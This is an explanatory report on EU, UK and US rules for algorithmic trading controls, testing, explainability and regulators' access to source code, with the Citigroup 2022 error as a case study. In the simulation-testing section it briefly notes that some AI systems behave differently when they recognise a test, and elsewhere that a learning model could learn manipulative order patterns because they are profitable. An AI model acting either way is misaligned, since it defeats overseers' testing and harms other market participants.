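where the firm chooses *c*, *V* and *N*. The price collar blocks an order priced too far from the market. The firm must apply it to each order and also over a period of time, so that a series of small steps cannot add up to a large move. The limits on value and volume overlap, but the volume limit needs no price, which makes it useful when a data feed fails as Citigroup's did.

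The fourth control caps the number of messages (new orders, changes and cancellations) that a firm sends to a trading venue. Once trading had begun, Citigroup's systems suspended 242 orders, the great majority of which had exceeded a similar limit on the rate of messages. Only eight, worth $2.4 billion, triggered the control for large price moves.

The fifth is a throttle on repeated execution, which disables the system after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated employee switches it back on. The PRA describes an earlier incident at Citigroup in which such a throttle would have helped. In May 2021 the firm's order router got stuck on one client's order and sent the exchange about 600 new orders a second. It had generated 1,066,493 child orders by the time staff stopped it. Citigroup had meant to remove a redundant check, but a software bug had also switched off the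 control against duplicate orders. The exchange noticed the problem, but the firm's own monitoring staff did not, because a disabled control sends no alerts. At that speed, a separate throttle set at 1,000 executions would have stopped the router in under two seconds.

A parallel rule, which Better Regulation reproduces, requires exchanges to run their own price collars and limits on order value and volume. But ESMA does not let firms rely on the exchanges' controls alone. It also expects firms' own controls to cover every order they send, however small, including market makers' continuous price quotes.

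### Cancelling orders and watching them

RTS 6 also has rules for when these controls fail. Article 12 requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on every venue. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty program without shutting down everything else.

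A kill function cannot undo a trade, so its value depends on how soon someone uses it. Article 16 therefore requires both the trader in charge and a risk control team that does not report to that trader to watch algorithmic trading as it happens. Their systems must alert them within five seconds of a problem. ESMA adds that the head of a trading desk is not independent enough for the risk control role, and that an IT department lacks the authority to challenge a trader.

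Citigroup's systems generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders in the six seconds after 8:56:40. But the team that normally watched for these was on leave, and at 8:48 it had handed over to a desk that usually dealt with outside clients. While prices fell, staff on that desk called other parts of the firm and read newswires to find out why. They did not connect the fall with the alerts on their own system. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out all but eight of the alerts. The team sent an email about the problem at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

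The trader found the mistake by accident at 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade. Instead of the expected long position of $1.075 billion, the trader saw a short position of $800 million that was growing rapidly. Cancelling the basket then took several attempts and more than three minutes. This delay was also expensive, because the algorithm sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute that morning.

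### What makes a block hard

After the Nordic crash, ESMA and the national supervisors spent 2024 reviewing pre-trade controls across the EU. They found that most firms had them, but practices differed and were "not always robust". ESMA responded with detailed guidance in its February 2026 briefing. The guidance is not binding, but firms must have the controls in Article 15.

ESMA requires that traders be unable to get around a hard block by overriding it, changing its settings, or splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Firms may still release a blocked order in exceptional cases, but under Article 15 the risk management team must verify it and a designated person must authorize it.

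Soft blocks are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them. They should have lower thresholds than hard blocks and alert monitoring staff as well as the trader. Overriding one should require a deliberate step, such as re-entering the order's details. This would probably have helped at Citigroup, where the trader dismissed 646 warnings with a single click. Having to type the basket's value in dollars would have given the trader another chance to notice that the 58 million was in the wrong box.

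Warnings also lose their effect when people see them too often. In November 2020 another trader on the same desk clicked through a pop-up that would have explained why some orders were trading slowly. The trader told Citigroup that such pop-ups often appeared because of problems with market data. Earlier that year the firm's internal auditors had reported that nobody in the region was checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

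ESMA wants trading, risk management and compliance staff to set the limits together, with help from IT. Traders know what the market can absorb, risk managers know how much the firm can afford to lose, and compliance staff know the legal constraints. Traders who set the limits alone have a reason to make them generous. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size in one pricing system about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of these changes were increases, however.

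### A worked example

The Citigroup basket was so large that even loose limits on individual orders blocked more than half of it. A smaller mistake can get past every check on child orders. Suppose a trader wants to sell €5 million of a share priced at €100, which is 50,000 shares, but enters 5,000,000 as the number of shares. The parent order is then worth €500 million. If a million of these shares trade on a normal day, the order equals five days' trading.

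An algorithm splits the order into 5,000 child orders of 1,000 shares and sends one every 5.76 seconds over eight hours. The firm has the following limits.

| Control | Limit | The mistaken order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar on each child order | 3% from the last price | 0.02% | Passes |
| Maximum value of a child order | €250,000 | €100,000 | Passes |
| Maximum volume of a child order | 5,000 shares | 1,000 shares | Passes |
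| Message limit | 100 a second | One every 5.76 seconds | Passes |
| Throttle on repeated execution | 6,000 child orders | 5,000 child orders | Passes |
| Running total of child orders | Size of the parent order | Equal to the parent order | Passes |
| Maximum value of the parent order | €20 million | €500 million | Blocked |

Without the last control, the algorithm would start selling. Suppose each child order lowers the price by 0.02%. After *n* child orders the price is

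100 × 0.9998ⁿ

After 1,000 child orders, or 96 minutes, the share price is about €82, down 18%, even though no order was priced more than 0.02% from the one before. The 50 child orders that the trader intended would have lowered the price by 1%.

A 5% collar that also measured the price move since the start of the order would stop the algorithm after 257 child orders, or about 25 minutes. By then the firm would have sold five times as many shares as it meant to, whereas the limit on the parent order blocks the mistake before the first sale.

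The running total does not catch an error like Citigroup's, because the algorithm is correctly carrying out a wrong instruction. It catches cases where the order is correct but the algorithm overfills it, as Knight Capital's router did. ESMA therefore expects firms to keep a running total as well as set limits on parent and child orders.

The limit on the parent order would fail if the system could not calculate the order's value and let it through anyway. Citigroup's $100 million soft block failed in a similar way when it displayed a warning with no number. It is safer to block any order whose value is unknown, or to have a second limit based on the number of shares.

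### How tight a limit should be

RTS 6 does not set the size of the limits, so a firm has to weigh the mistakes a limit would stop against the legitimate orders it would block. Citigroup's hard block on individual orders, set at $2 billion, was clearly too loose. The basket the trader intended would have contained 349 orders averaging about $166,000, so the limit was some 12,000 times the average order. Even in the mistaken basket, the average order was about $1.3 billion, and most orders were within the limit. Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million three days after the crash.

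The right limit for a whole basket is less obvious. The client's trade that morning gave Citigroup an exposure of more than $1 billion, so a hard block at $100 million could have interfered with legitimate hedging. The $4 billion limit would allow hedges of that size and still stop the trader's error. Typing a dollar amount into the units box multiplied the order by about 7,684, so the limit would stop this error for any intended basket above roughly $520,000. But it would also allow a mistaken basket of $3 billion, more than twice what Citigroup sold.

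Limits also become outdated. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the desk that handled electronic orders raised the threshold to 15%, presumably to keep ordinary orders from being suspended. Nobody reviewed the change until after the crash. Since the Nordic indices fell by 6.5% to 8%, a 5% threshold would probably have suspended many more orders there. The FCA criticized the failure to review the change more than the change itself.

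ESMA asks firms to base their limits on data, record how often each one takes effect, and review them periodically and after major changes in the market. These records are helpful but need interpretation, because a limit that never blocks anything may be too loose, or the desk may not have made a serious mistake yet. The firm's past errors are a better test of whether a limit is too loose, as the Merrill Lynch case showed.

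Even well-chosen limits cannot stop a harmful order of ordinary size. According to the PRA, a client asked Citigroup in May 2018 to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares of one company at the closing price, to move a position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff split the purchase into two smaller orders, and the first, for 2 million shares with no price limit, reached the closing auction in time. Staff had not yet seen that the exchange had also rejected the sale, so no matching sale reached the auction. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The order was small enough for the exchange to accept, and it was harmful only because the matching sale was missing.

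Deliberate manipulation is even harder to stop with order limits, because a spoofer's orders can be normal in size, price and rate. RTS 6 therefore requires a separate surveillance system that looks for suspicious patterns across a firm's orders and trades. Its alerts may come as late as the next trading day.

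## Testing algorithms before use: Europe's rules and a British review of ten firms

Order limits and surveillance apply to an algorithm that is already trading. RTS 6 also requires firms to test each algorithm before they use it, release it cautiously and review it every year. Firms do almost all of this testing themselves, and supervisors mostly see the paperwork afterwards. The protection it provides therefore depends heavily on what each test can find and how seriously the firm takes it.

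### Method and sign-off

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation, known as RTS 6, requires it to have clear methods for development and testing. These must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it complies with RTS 6 and each trading venue's rules, and that it does not contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also keep working in stressed markets, and the firm must be able to switch it off. A person chosen by senior management then authorizes the release.

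To test for unintended behavior, a firm first has to write down what it intends. The FCA found that many trading firms keep an inventory that describes each algorithm's objective, its owner, the people who may operate it and the markets it trades. A tester can then compare what the algorithm does with its stated objective, without reading the code. This works well for an execution algorithm that should buy 12% of an order in a given half-hour, but less well for a machine-learning model whose only stated purpose is to predict prices accurately, because the model could do that and still trade in unexpected ways.

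The firm must record each material change to its trading software, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. An investigator could use this record to quickly find a change like the one Knight Capital made to its order counter in 2005, but the record would not show what the change had broken.

The duties to test and sign off apply only to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders. A program that chooses investments is exempt if people place the resulting orders by hand, because RTS 6 bases its testing requirements on how much an algorithm could disturb the market.

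### Conformance testing

Article 6 requires conformance testing, a check that an algorithm or trading system communicates correctly with a venue's systems. A firm must run this test when it joins a venue, when the venue materially changes its systems, and before deploying or materially updating an algorithm. Firms that reach the market through another firm's direct access run similar tests with that provider.

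The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), usually called RTS 7, is a companion regulation for trading venues that lists what the test covers. The algorithm must enter, change and cancel orders correctly and process the venue's data. The test also covers technical problems. For example, it checks whether the command to cancel open orders works when the connection drops and how the system handles lost or outdated prices.

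In a simple test, an algorithm might enter an order to buy 1,000 shares at €100, lower the price to €99.95 and then cancel the order. It passes if the venue's test system handles all three messages as expected. The test does not show whether the order made sense or what the algorithm would do next. A spoofing program could pass easily, because its orders and cancellations are technically correct. Knight's Power Peg would probably have passed too, since each of its orders was valid.

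Conformance testing is still useful because a system that misreads data can do a lot of harm, as it did at Citigroup when a missing index price produced a false total on the trader's screen. An exchange's test might not cover a bank's internal screens, but RTS 6 covers order management systems as well as algorithms, so firms have to check for such faults themselves.

The venue must provide facilities for conformance testing, and its members must use them. The venue gives each member's results only to that member, so a supervisor would have to ask for them.

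### Simulated markets

A firm needs a simulation to find out how an algorithm trades. Article 7 requires the firm to test for unintended behavior and disorderly trading in an environment separate from its live systems. The firm may build this environment or use one from a venue, a vendor or its access provider. The separation matters because test data can otherwise affect live trading, as happened in October 2011 when a trading desk at Knight sent out real quotes based on test data.

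But a test environment can differ from the live one. A simulation of Knight's new code in 2012 would have found nothing wrong, because the errors came from the one live server where that code was missing. A firm therefore also has to check that every live server is running the version it tested.

According to the FCA, some firms test their algorithms in invented scenarios, others replay past periods of market stress, and some do both. A replay uses events that really happened, but the recorded market cannot react to the algorithm. The selling program in the flash crash, with its target of 9% of the previous minute's volume, is a good example of why this matters. If the recording contains *V₀* contracts of trading a minute, the program sells 0.09*V₀* a minute in the replay. In a live market, its own sales add to the volume, and so do the trades of buyers who quickly resell. Suppose that each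 contract it sells leads to trading in *k* more contracts within the minute. Its sales in the next minute are then

Sₜ₊₁ = 0.09 × (V₀ + (1 + k)Sₜ)

With *k* = 5, sales settle at about 0.196*V₀* a minute, more than twice the rate in the replay. If *k* is above about 10, sales keep growing until the order is complete. An invented scenario could include this feedback, but someone would have to think of it and guess how strongly other traders would react. Some AI systems also behave differently when they recognize a test, which is a bigger concern with general-purpose agents.

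RTS 7 requires members to certify to the venue that they have tested each algorithm to avoid disorderly trading, and to explain how they tested it. The venue must offer either a simulator or test symbols, which are instruments set aside for testing, but members may test in other ways. The venue does not have to check whether the tests were adequate or what they showed.

Someone outside the firm therefore verifies that an algorithm can cancel an order, while the venue can rely on the firm's own assurance that the algorithm will not disrupt the market. Preventing disruption matters far more to the public. The arrangement has a practical basis, because an exchange can check messages against its own technical rules but has no agreed pass mark for behavior in a crisis. Venues must assess their members' compliance with the conditions of membership every year, and they can suspend a firm's access.

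### First live trades

Article 8 requires controlled deployment. Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues it uses. The preamble to RTS 6 calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage, even if the algorithm has already worked well on another venue. Article 8 does not specify how strict the limits should be or how long they should last.

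At this point the algorithm trades with real traders for the first time, so the firm can observe reactions that its simulator left out. The firms in the FCA's review began with small pilot trades and examined them closely. They also released algorithms slowly and in phases, which is sensible because a firm learns little from a pilot about trading at full size. In the worked example of the mistaken €500 million order, a pilot of ten child orders would have lowered the price by only 0.2%, which a firm could easily mistake for ordinary fluctuation.

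### Annual reviews and stress tests

Under Article 9, a firm must review its algorithms, governance, business continuity plans and overall compliance once a year. Its risk management function must draw up a validation report with help from technical staff. Internal auditors check the report, if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies the review finds. Article 9 does not require the firm to send the report to a regulator, but supervisors can ask for it.

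ESMA expects firms to go through RTS 6 article by article in the self-assessment and state whether they comply with each one. This format makes gaps in procedures easy to spot, but it is less likely to uncover a danger that nobody at the firm has considered. A firm could complete it as narrowly as Knight and Merrill Lynch reviewed their controls. Having an outsider check the self-assessment may help. Some firms in the FCA's review had external auditors do this, and the auditors often recommended improvements.

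As part of the annual review, Article 10 requires firms to stress-test their systems at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The firm's controls have to withstand this load too. This matters particularly for the kill function, because a firm is most likely to need it when its systems are already overloaded.

The six-month window is a weakness. Suppose a firm's traffic peaked at 10,000 messages a second in a turbulent March and at 4,000 between May and October. A stress test in November would need to reach only 8,000, less than the systems had already handled in March. RTS 7 requires exchanges to have capacity for twice their highest rate of the past five years. If firms had to use the same window, this firm would test at 20,000 or more.

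The test checks only whether the systems can handle the load, so they could pass when the algorithm trades badly under it. A faulty algorithm might even do more damage on a robust system, because nothing would slow it down.

ESMA also expects firms to test their pre-trade controls before first using them, after a major change to the software that runs them, and after any incident or market shift that casts doubt on them. At Citigroup in 2021, deliberately trying to send a duplicate order in a test environment would have revealed that a software bug had switched off the control.

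### What the FCA found at ten firms

The FCA's review, published in August 2025, gives some evidence of how firms carry out these duties. It covered ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Officials checked whether each firm's latest self-assessment dealt with every part of RTS 6 and whether the evidence supported its conclusions. The FCA did not report testing any algorithm itself, so its findings are mostly about the quality of the firms' procedures.

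| Area | Sound | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Better self-assessments than in a 2018 review; mostly complete inventories of algorithms | Some self-assessments that skipped parts of RTS 6; outdated policies; some compliance staff with too little technical knowledge to challenge traders |
| Conformance testing | Compliance at most firms; many more tests than the venue required at some | Poorly defined procedures at some firms, sometimes with poor records |
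| Simulation | Frequent tests at some firms, with data from new market crises added quickly | Unsophisticated tests at some firms, or too few market scenarios |
| Deployment | Slow, phased releases with small pilot trades | No formal procedure at some firms, often with unclear responsibility for key steps |
| Pre-trade controls | Adequate at all ten firms | Unclear ownership in certain cases; some compliance staff with a weak grasp of the controls |
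| Surveillance | Systems that many firms had adapted to their own trading; clear procedures for alerts at most | Too little investment at certain firms; in some cases, a few people handling a large volume of alerts |

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls on their orders, but the quality of their simulations varied widely. One likely reason is that an order limit protects the firm from its own mistakes, while much of the benefit of a good simulation goes to others in the market. The FCA warned that strong controls do not replace proper testing.

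Some firms also tested mainly whether an algorithm worked, and considered market abuse more thoroughly in surveillance after the trades. This is a significant gap for algorithms that learn. A model could learn a manipulative pattern of orders because it is profitable, and it would score well in a simulation that measured only profit and technical reliability. Surveillance might catch the pattern later, but only after other traders had lost money.

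The FCA gave each firm individual feedback and asked some for attestations, which are formal statements that a firm has done or will do what the regulator requires. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, states that the FCA asked two firms for attestations and had made no further data requests since the review. The FCA replied in September 2025, only weeks after publishing the review, so the lack of further requests is weak evidence of poor follow-up. An attestation has the same limitation as the certificate that Knight's chief executive signed.

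Banks have had similar trouble more recently. The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026) lists algorithmic trading controls among the key areas in its November update. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the regulator found failures that led to undetected monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions, both of which Citigroup had experienced in 2022.

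### Britain's version of the rules

The FCA judged the ten firms against Britain's own version of RTS 6, and Britain does not seem to have changed its substance since. In February 2026, the official text on the government's website still had the original wording of the rules on testing and deployment, although the site does not show amendments that the FCA makes under its own powers. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 provides for the repeal of RTS 6, but a July 2024 copy of the regulation listed the repeal as not yet in effect.

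The FCA is closer to revising the rules for trading venues. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026) reports that the FCA proposed in July to move RTS 7 into its own handbook, with a final decision due in the first half of 2027. RTS 6 is not among the standards the law firm lists. British and EU firms therefore still have largely the same testing duties, although ESMA wrote its 2026 guidance only for the EU.

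### When retraining requires a new test

RTS 6 requires new testing before a "substantial update" and a review before a "material change", but defines neither term. ESMA treats the two as equivalent and takes them to cover any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior, risks or compliance with the rules. The law firm Macfarlanes calls this definition broad in its commentary *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*.

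ESMA also says it would be good practice to consider new tests after certain changes, including a new rule for choosing prices, a move into another market, a different data supplier and the retraining of a machine-learning component. Retraining can therefore be a material change, but ESMA does not say that it always is. Taken literally, its definition of a material change would cover almost all retraining, because retraining is meant to change the model's forecasts.

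The difference matters for firms that retrain their models often. If every weekly update counted as material, a firm would need 52 authorizations and 52 rounds of conformance testing a year for one algorithm. Most of the conformance tests would be a waste of time, because new weights in a forecasting model seldom affect how the software enters or cancels an order. A firm would do better to simulate the new version each week and save conformance tests for changes to the parts that communicate with the venue. Article 11 leaves some room for this, since it requires the depth of a review to match the size of the change.

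Small changes can also add up. Suppose a firm retrains a model every week and counts an update as material if the new version would make a different decision in more than 5% of a fixed set of recorded market situations. Each version differs from the previous one in only 1% of them, so no update requires a new test. After a year, the model could differ from the last tested version in as many as 52% of the situations. ESMA warns about this accumulation but does not prescribe a remedy. One simple remedy is to compare each new version with the last tested version instead of the previous week's. If each update changed decisions in different situations, the firm would then have to retest after the sixth update. The firm can make this comparison without knowing why the model's decisions changed.

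A program that keeps learning while it trades is harder to test before use, because each update replaces the version that was tested. ESMA maintains that the existing rules require algorithms to be "testable and controllable". A firm could satisfy this by freezing the model during trading and testing each new version before release. If the firm lets the model learn continuously, it has to limit how much the model can change between tests or accept that its test results describe an earlier version.

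### Explaining what AI does

The EU's AI Act adds little to these duties. Its strictest requirements, such as an assessment before a system goes on the market, apply to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, and these do not currently include algorithmic trading. ESMA points out that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review, and that a trading system intended to interact directly with people may have to meet transparency requirements. Some trading algorithms probably fall outside the Act. Its definition of an AI system, which Macfarlanes quotes, covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and a simple schedule written by a programmer arguably does not do that.

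The demand for explanation comes from RTS 6, which does not mention AI. Article 2 requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. ESMA concludes from this that firms must be able to "adequately explain how AI impacts their algorithms' decision-making".

This goes further than Article 2, but how much further depends on what counts as an adequate explanation. The AFM gives the example of a model that uses 1,000 features to predict whether a price will rise. A firm could explain that the model estimates a probability, that a hand-written rule sends a buy order if the estimate is high enough, and that fixed limits restrict the size of the order. A compliance officer could understand this without knowing the model's weights. With some testing, the firm could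 also describe how the model usually responds when, for instance, sellers suddenly outnumber buyers. Explaining why the model predicted a rise at 10:14 on a particular morning is much harder, and only this explanation requires interpretability.

The rules arguably require that last kind of explanation. According to the preamble to the European Commission's regulation, the annual self-assessment should give a firm a "full understanding" of its algorithms and their risks, a much higher standard than a general understanding. Article 3 also requires firms to have enough staff with sufficient technical knowledge of the algorithms. The AFM's wish for explanations after disorderly trading also supports this reading.

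However, the weaker reading is more convincing. ESMA derives its demand from an article about compliance staff, who need only a general understanding, and its briefing is not binding. A preamble can help with interpreting a regulation but does not create a duty by itself. ESMA also acknowledges that firms already use neural networks, reinforcement learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, and it tells them to account for the full range of possible signals when they set their order limits. It does not object to these models, though it would have to object to many of them if it wanted an explanation of every forecast.

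British regulators seem to take a similar approach. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA holds that a firm remains responsible for models from outside suppliers and that a lack of access to an explanation is "not a defence". This does not oblige a firm to explain every decision its model makes, but a firm that cannot explain the model still risks being held responsible for its behavior.

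Even the weaker demand is useful, because to meet it a firm has to know where its models are, what they control and what happens when they are wrong. Some of the compliance staff in the FCA's review would have struggled with that even for ordinary algorithms.

The demand becomes harder to meet as a model takes over more of the trading decision. If one neural network turned market data directly into orders, there would be no hand-written rule to describe. The firm could explain what data the network received, what goal its developers set in training and how it behaved in tests, but little about how it reached a decision. ESMA does not say whether that would be adequate. Perhaps few firms need an answer yet. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October found only limited use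 of AI for autonomous trading.

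## The US plan to collect source code and why it was dropped

European rules require a firm to explain how its algorithms work, but supervisors normally leave the code with the firm. In November 2015 the CFTC, which oversees US futures markets, proposed giving its staff access to trading firms' source code without a subpoena. It weakened the plan a year later and dropped it in June 2020, along with proposed requirements for risk controls and for preserving old code.

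### The 2015 proposal

The plan was part of a broad set of rules called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), algorithms were on at least one side of more than 60% of futures trading in roughly the two years to October 2014. Some of the firms using these algorithms had never registered with the CFTC because they traded only their own money.

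The CFTC wanted these firms to register as "floor traders", a legal category that originally covered people shouting orders in a trading pit. The legal definition also covers trading in any "other place" that an exchange provides, and the CFTC argued that this included electronic platforms. A firm would have to register if it used algorithms to trade for itself and sent orders to an exchange without routing them through the broker that cleared its trades. The CFTC estimated that Regulation AT would cover about 420 firms, including those already registered for other reasons.

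Orders from these firms would pass through controls at the trading firm, its clearing broker and the exchange. The trading firm and the broker would each limit the number of messages and the price and size of orders, and each would need a kill function. Trading firms would also have to test their algorithms, monitor them continuously and send each exchange an annual report with the exact settings of their pre-trade controls. That report could have been very useful for spotting limits as loose as Merrill Lynch's.

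The most controversial proposed requirement was that each firm keep a "source code repository" containing all the code it used in live trading, with a record of who made each material change, when, and why. The repository would fall under the CFTC's general rule on business records, so staff could inspect it without a subpoena or a vote by the commissioners. A law-firm note co-written by Selig warned that the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect the code "for any reason".

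The CFTC planned for each firm to keep its own code and produce it when asked. The word "repository" caused some confusion, but the CFTC did not plan to store the industry's code itself or to collect it regularly.

### The 2016 revision

Commenters objected to the plan's rules on access to source code, its three levels of controls and the number of firms it covered, which some estimated to be in the thousands. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) revised the plan on each of these points.

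| | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | About 420 | About 120, each trading at least 20,000 contracts a day on average |
| Pre-trade controls | At the trading firm, its clearing broker and the exchange | At the exchange, and at either the trading firm or its broker |
| Annual report to exchanges | Exact settings of the controls | A certificate of compliance |
| Access to code | On request by staff | By subpoena or "special call", both requiring a vote of the commissioners |

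A special call is a demand for information that the CFTC's market surveillance staff normally issue on their own authority. The commissioners would have to approve each special call for source code. The CFTC said it typically used subpoenas to investigate suspected violations, whereas a special call would help it understand an unusual event even if it suspected nobody of breaking the law.

The revision also improved the list of records that firms would have to keep for five years: their source code, records of material changes and system logs. The definition of source code now included parameters, formulas, configuration files and logic built into computer chips. But a firm would have to keep change records and logs only if it produced them in the ordinary course of business.

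The commissioners approved the revision for public comment by two votes to one on November 4, 2016.

### The case for access

Supporters mainly wanted regulators to be able to reconstruct failures. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the CFTC that without code, regulators faced "the impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone". The flash crash gives this argument some support, because the large seller's code and logs would probably have settled the dispute over what kind of orders it used.

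Code can also help prove intent, as it did in the spoofing case against Michael Coscia. An instruction to cancel an order whenever it is about to trade is much stronger evidence than a pattern of cancellations. A permanent record of who made each change to the code might also deter misconduct, although it is hard to say how much.

In a statement the CFTC published with the revision, Timothy Massad, its chairman in 2016, also argued that "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines." The CFTC had inspected human traders' records for years, including confidential plans and positions, and he saw no reason to treat automated traders more gently.

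All these arguments hold only if the firm still has the version of the code that did the trading. Several industry groups accepted the plan's requirement to keep that code. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, supported requiring firms to preserve code and track changes to it, and objected mainly to the repository and the terms of access.

### The case against access

Opponents wanted firms to have a say in who saw their trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) stressed that a firm can challenge a subpoena, a safeguard that the special call lacked.

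This was also the main objection in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (Giancarlo, 2016). Giancarlo, the only commissioner who voted against the revision, pointed out that the CFTC could already obtain code by subpoena, and that a special call would be no faster because it needed the same vote. He thought the only real difference was that the owner would lose the chance to contest the scope, timing and manner of the demand. He also warned that surveillance staff could pass the code to enforcement staff, who would then not need a subpoena. He believed courts might find this unconstitutional, as an unreasonable search or a denial of due process.

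Giancarlo had a good point that special calls would add little to the CFTC's power. The CFTC's best reply was that it needed code after disruptions in which nobody was suspected of a violation, but Giancarlo thought it could easily enough obtain an administrative subpoena in those cases too. An example of a past investigation that failed for lack of a special call would have been more persuasive, but the CFTC did not give one.

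Opponents also feared that someone would steal the code from the government. Giancarlo cited recent breaches at several agencies, including the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. Massad replied that staff could read code in a secure room, on a computer with no network connection. Giancarlo wanted the rule itself to guarantee such protection, for example by having staff read code at the firm's offices. The two men were fairly close on this point, and a few more sentences in the rule could have removed much of the risk.

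Another practical problem was that many firms used software from outside vendors and had never seen its code, which some vendors refused to share. The 2016 revision would have let a trading firm rely on a vendor's certificate that it was keeping the necessary records, as long as the firm checked that the certificate was accurate. Giancarlo doubted that trading firms could do this. The FCA later found that some British firms barely understood their vendors' algorithms, which suggests that he was right.

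Several commenters doubted that the CFTC would learn much from code. Some thought its staff could not understand the code or lacked the resources to try. Others pointed out that code alone rarely explains a strange trade, because the cause may be a piece of market data or a changed setting. The CFTC sensibly responded by adding logs and parameters to the list of records, but this also broadened its demand for information.

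### The withdrawal

Giancarlo became acting chairman of the CFTC in January 2017, and the plan went no further. In June 2020, under his successor Heath Tarbert, the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw it. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected the registration of additional trading firms, access to code without a subpoena, and detailed lists of required controls. Later commissioners could propose these ideas again but would have to start over.

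Tarbert argued that a list of controls written in 2015 would have become outdated as technology changed. He called the demand for code the most problematic part of the plan. Brian Quintenz, who voted with him, thought the demand was probably unconstitutional. No court has decided whether it was, because the rule never took effect.

Commissioner Rostin Behnam dissented. He was particularly concerned about losing the risk controls, and argued that objections to a few parts of Regulation AT were "not a reason to throw away the rest". He cited Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on US dollar interest rates. In September and October 2019, the data generated by activity in these contracts reportedly increased tenfold. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and began disconnecting repeat offenders, but Behnam thought mandatory limits on messages could have prevented the episode.

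Behnam's example is convincing, and it has little to do with source code, because an exchange can count a firm's messages and block the excess without knowing why the algorithm sent them. Dan Berkovitz, the other commissioner who opposed the withdrawal, conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far" but thought its controls were worth keeping.

The demand for code seems to have damaged the rest of the plan, although it was not the only cause. Commenters had also attacked the registration of trading firms and the detailed controls, and the CFTC rejected both for separate reasons. But the duty to preserve code had support even within the industry, and the CFTC could have adopted it while relying on subpoenas to obtain the code.

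### The Electronic Trading Risk Principles

On the day of the withdrawal vote, the CFTC proposed three short rules called the Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which it adopted that December. They apply to all electronic trading and put the duties on exchanges:

- An exchange must have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions and system anomalies linked to electronic trading.
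- It must subject all electronic orders to its own pre-trade controls, for the same purpose.
- It must promptly notify the CFTC of significant disruptions and provide information about their causes and what it has done about them.

An exchange complies if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed", which the CFTC judges by an objective standard. The exchange chooses the limits, and the CFTC can review them and act if they are unreasonable. Tarbert thought exchanges were best placed to set limits because they know their own systems and suffer when those systems fail. But exchanges also earn fees from active traders, which gives them a reason not to restrict their best customers too tightly.

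The principles changed little at first. Quintenz, who supported them, believed that every exchange already had suitable rules and controls. Behnam complained that the proposal did not define "market disruption" or "system anomaly". Berkovitz voted to publish it for comment but expected it to have no practical effect. Flexible standards can still be useful if the regulator enforces them promptly, which the SEC failed to do with Merrill Lynch.

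The main difference from Regulation AT is that a firm trading only its own money answers mostly to the exchange, rather than the CFTC, for everyday risk controls, though it can still be prosecuted for manipulation. After a disruption, the exchange can tell the CFTC exactly which messages the firm sent, but it may not be able to explain why the firm's algorithm sent them, because it has no more access to the code than the CFTC does.

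### The European alternative

Article 17(2) of MiFID II gives European authorities a power between reading code and relying on exchanges. A firm that trades algorithmically must notify its home country's authority and the authorities that supervise the trading venues it uses. The home authority may require the firm, regularly or on a particular occasion, to describe its strategies, the parameters or limits on its systems, its main compliance and risk controls, and its testing. It may also request further information about the firm's algorithmic trading at any time. High-frequency traders must keep accurate, time-sequenced records of their orders, including cancellations, and provide them on request.

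Article 17(2) does not mention source code, though its power to request further information is broad enough that an authority might try to use it to obtain code. A description is usually more practical. An official can read ten pages about a strategy much faster than 100,000 lines of code, and a thief would learn less from the description. The official can also compare the description with the firm's orders. If a firm describes an algorithm as a market maker that quotes prices on both sides, but its orders to sell almost never trade, the authority can ask the firm to explain why.

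The weakness of a description is that the firm writes it, and may leave things out deliberately or make honest mistakes. Knight Capital would probably not have mentioned Power Peg in a description of its router, since it had stopped using the function nine years earlier.

### Would code access have exposed the tampering at Two Sigma?

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, was honestly mistaken about some of its own models. It stored some of their parameters in a database that employees could change without approval. The SEC found that employees had recognized this weakness by March 2019, but that the firm did not address it until August 2023. In January 2025, Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle SEC charges that it had failed to protect the models, without admitting or denying the findings.

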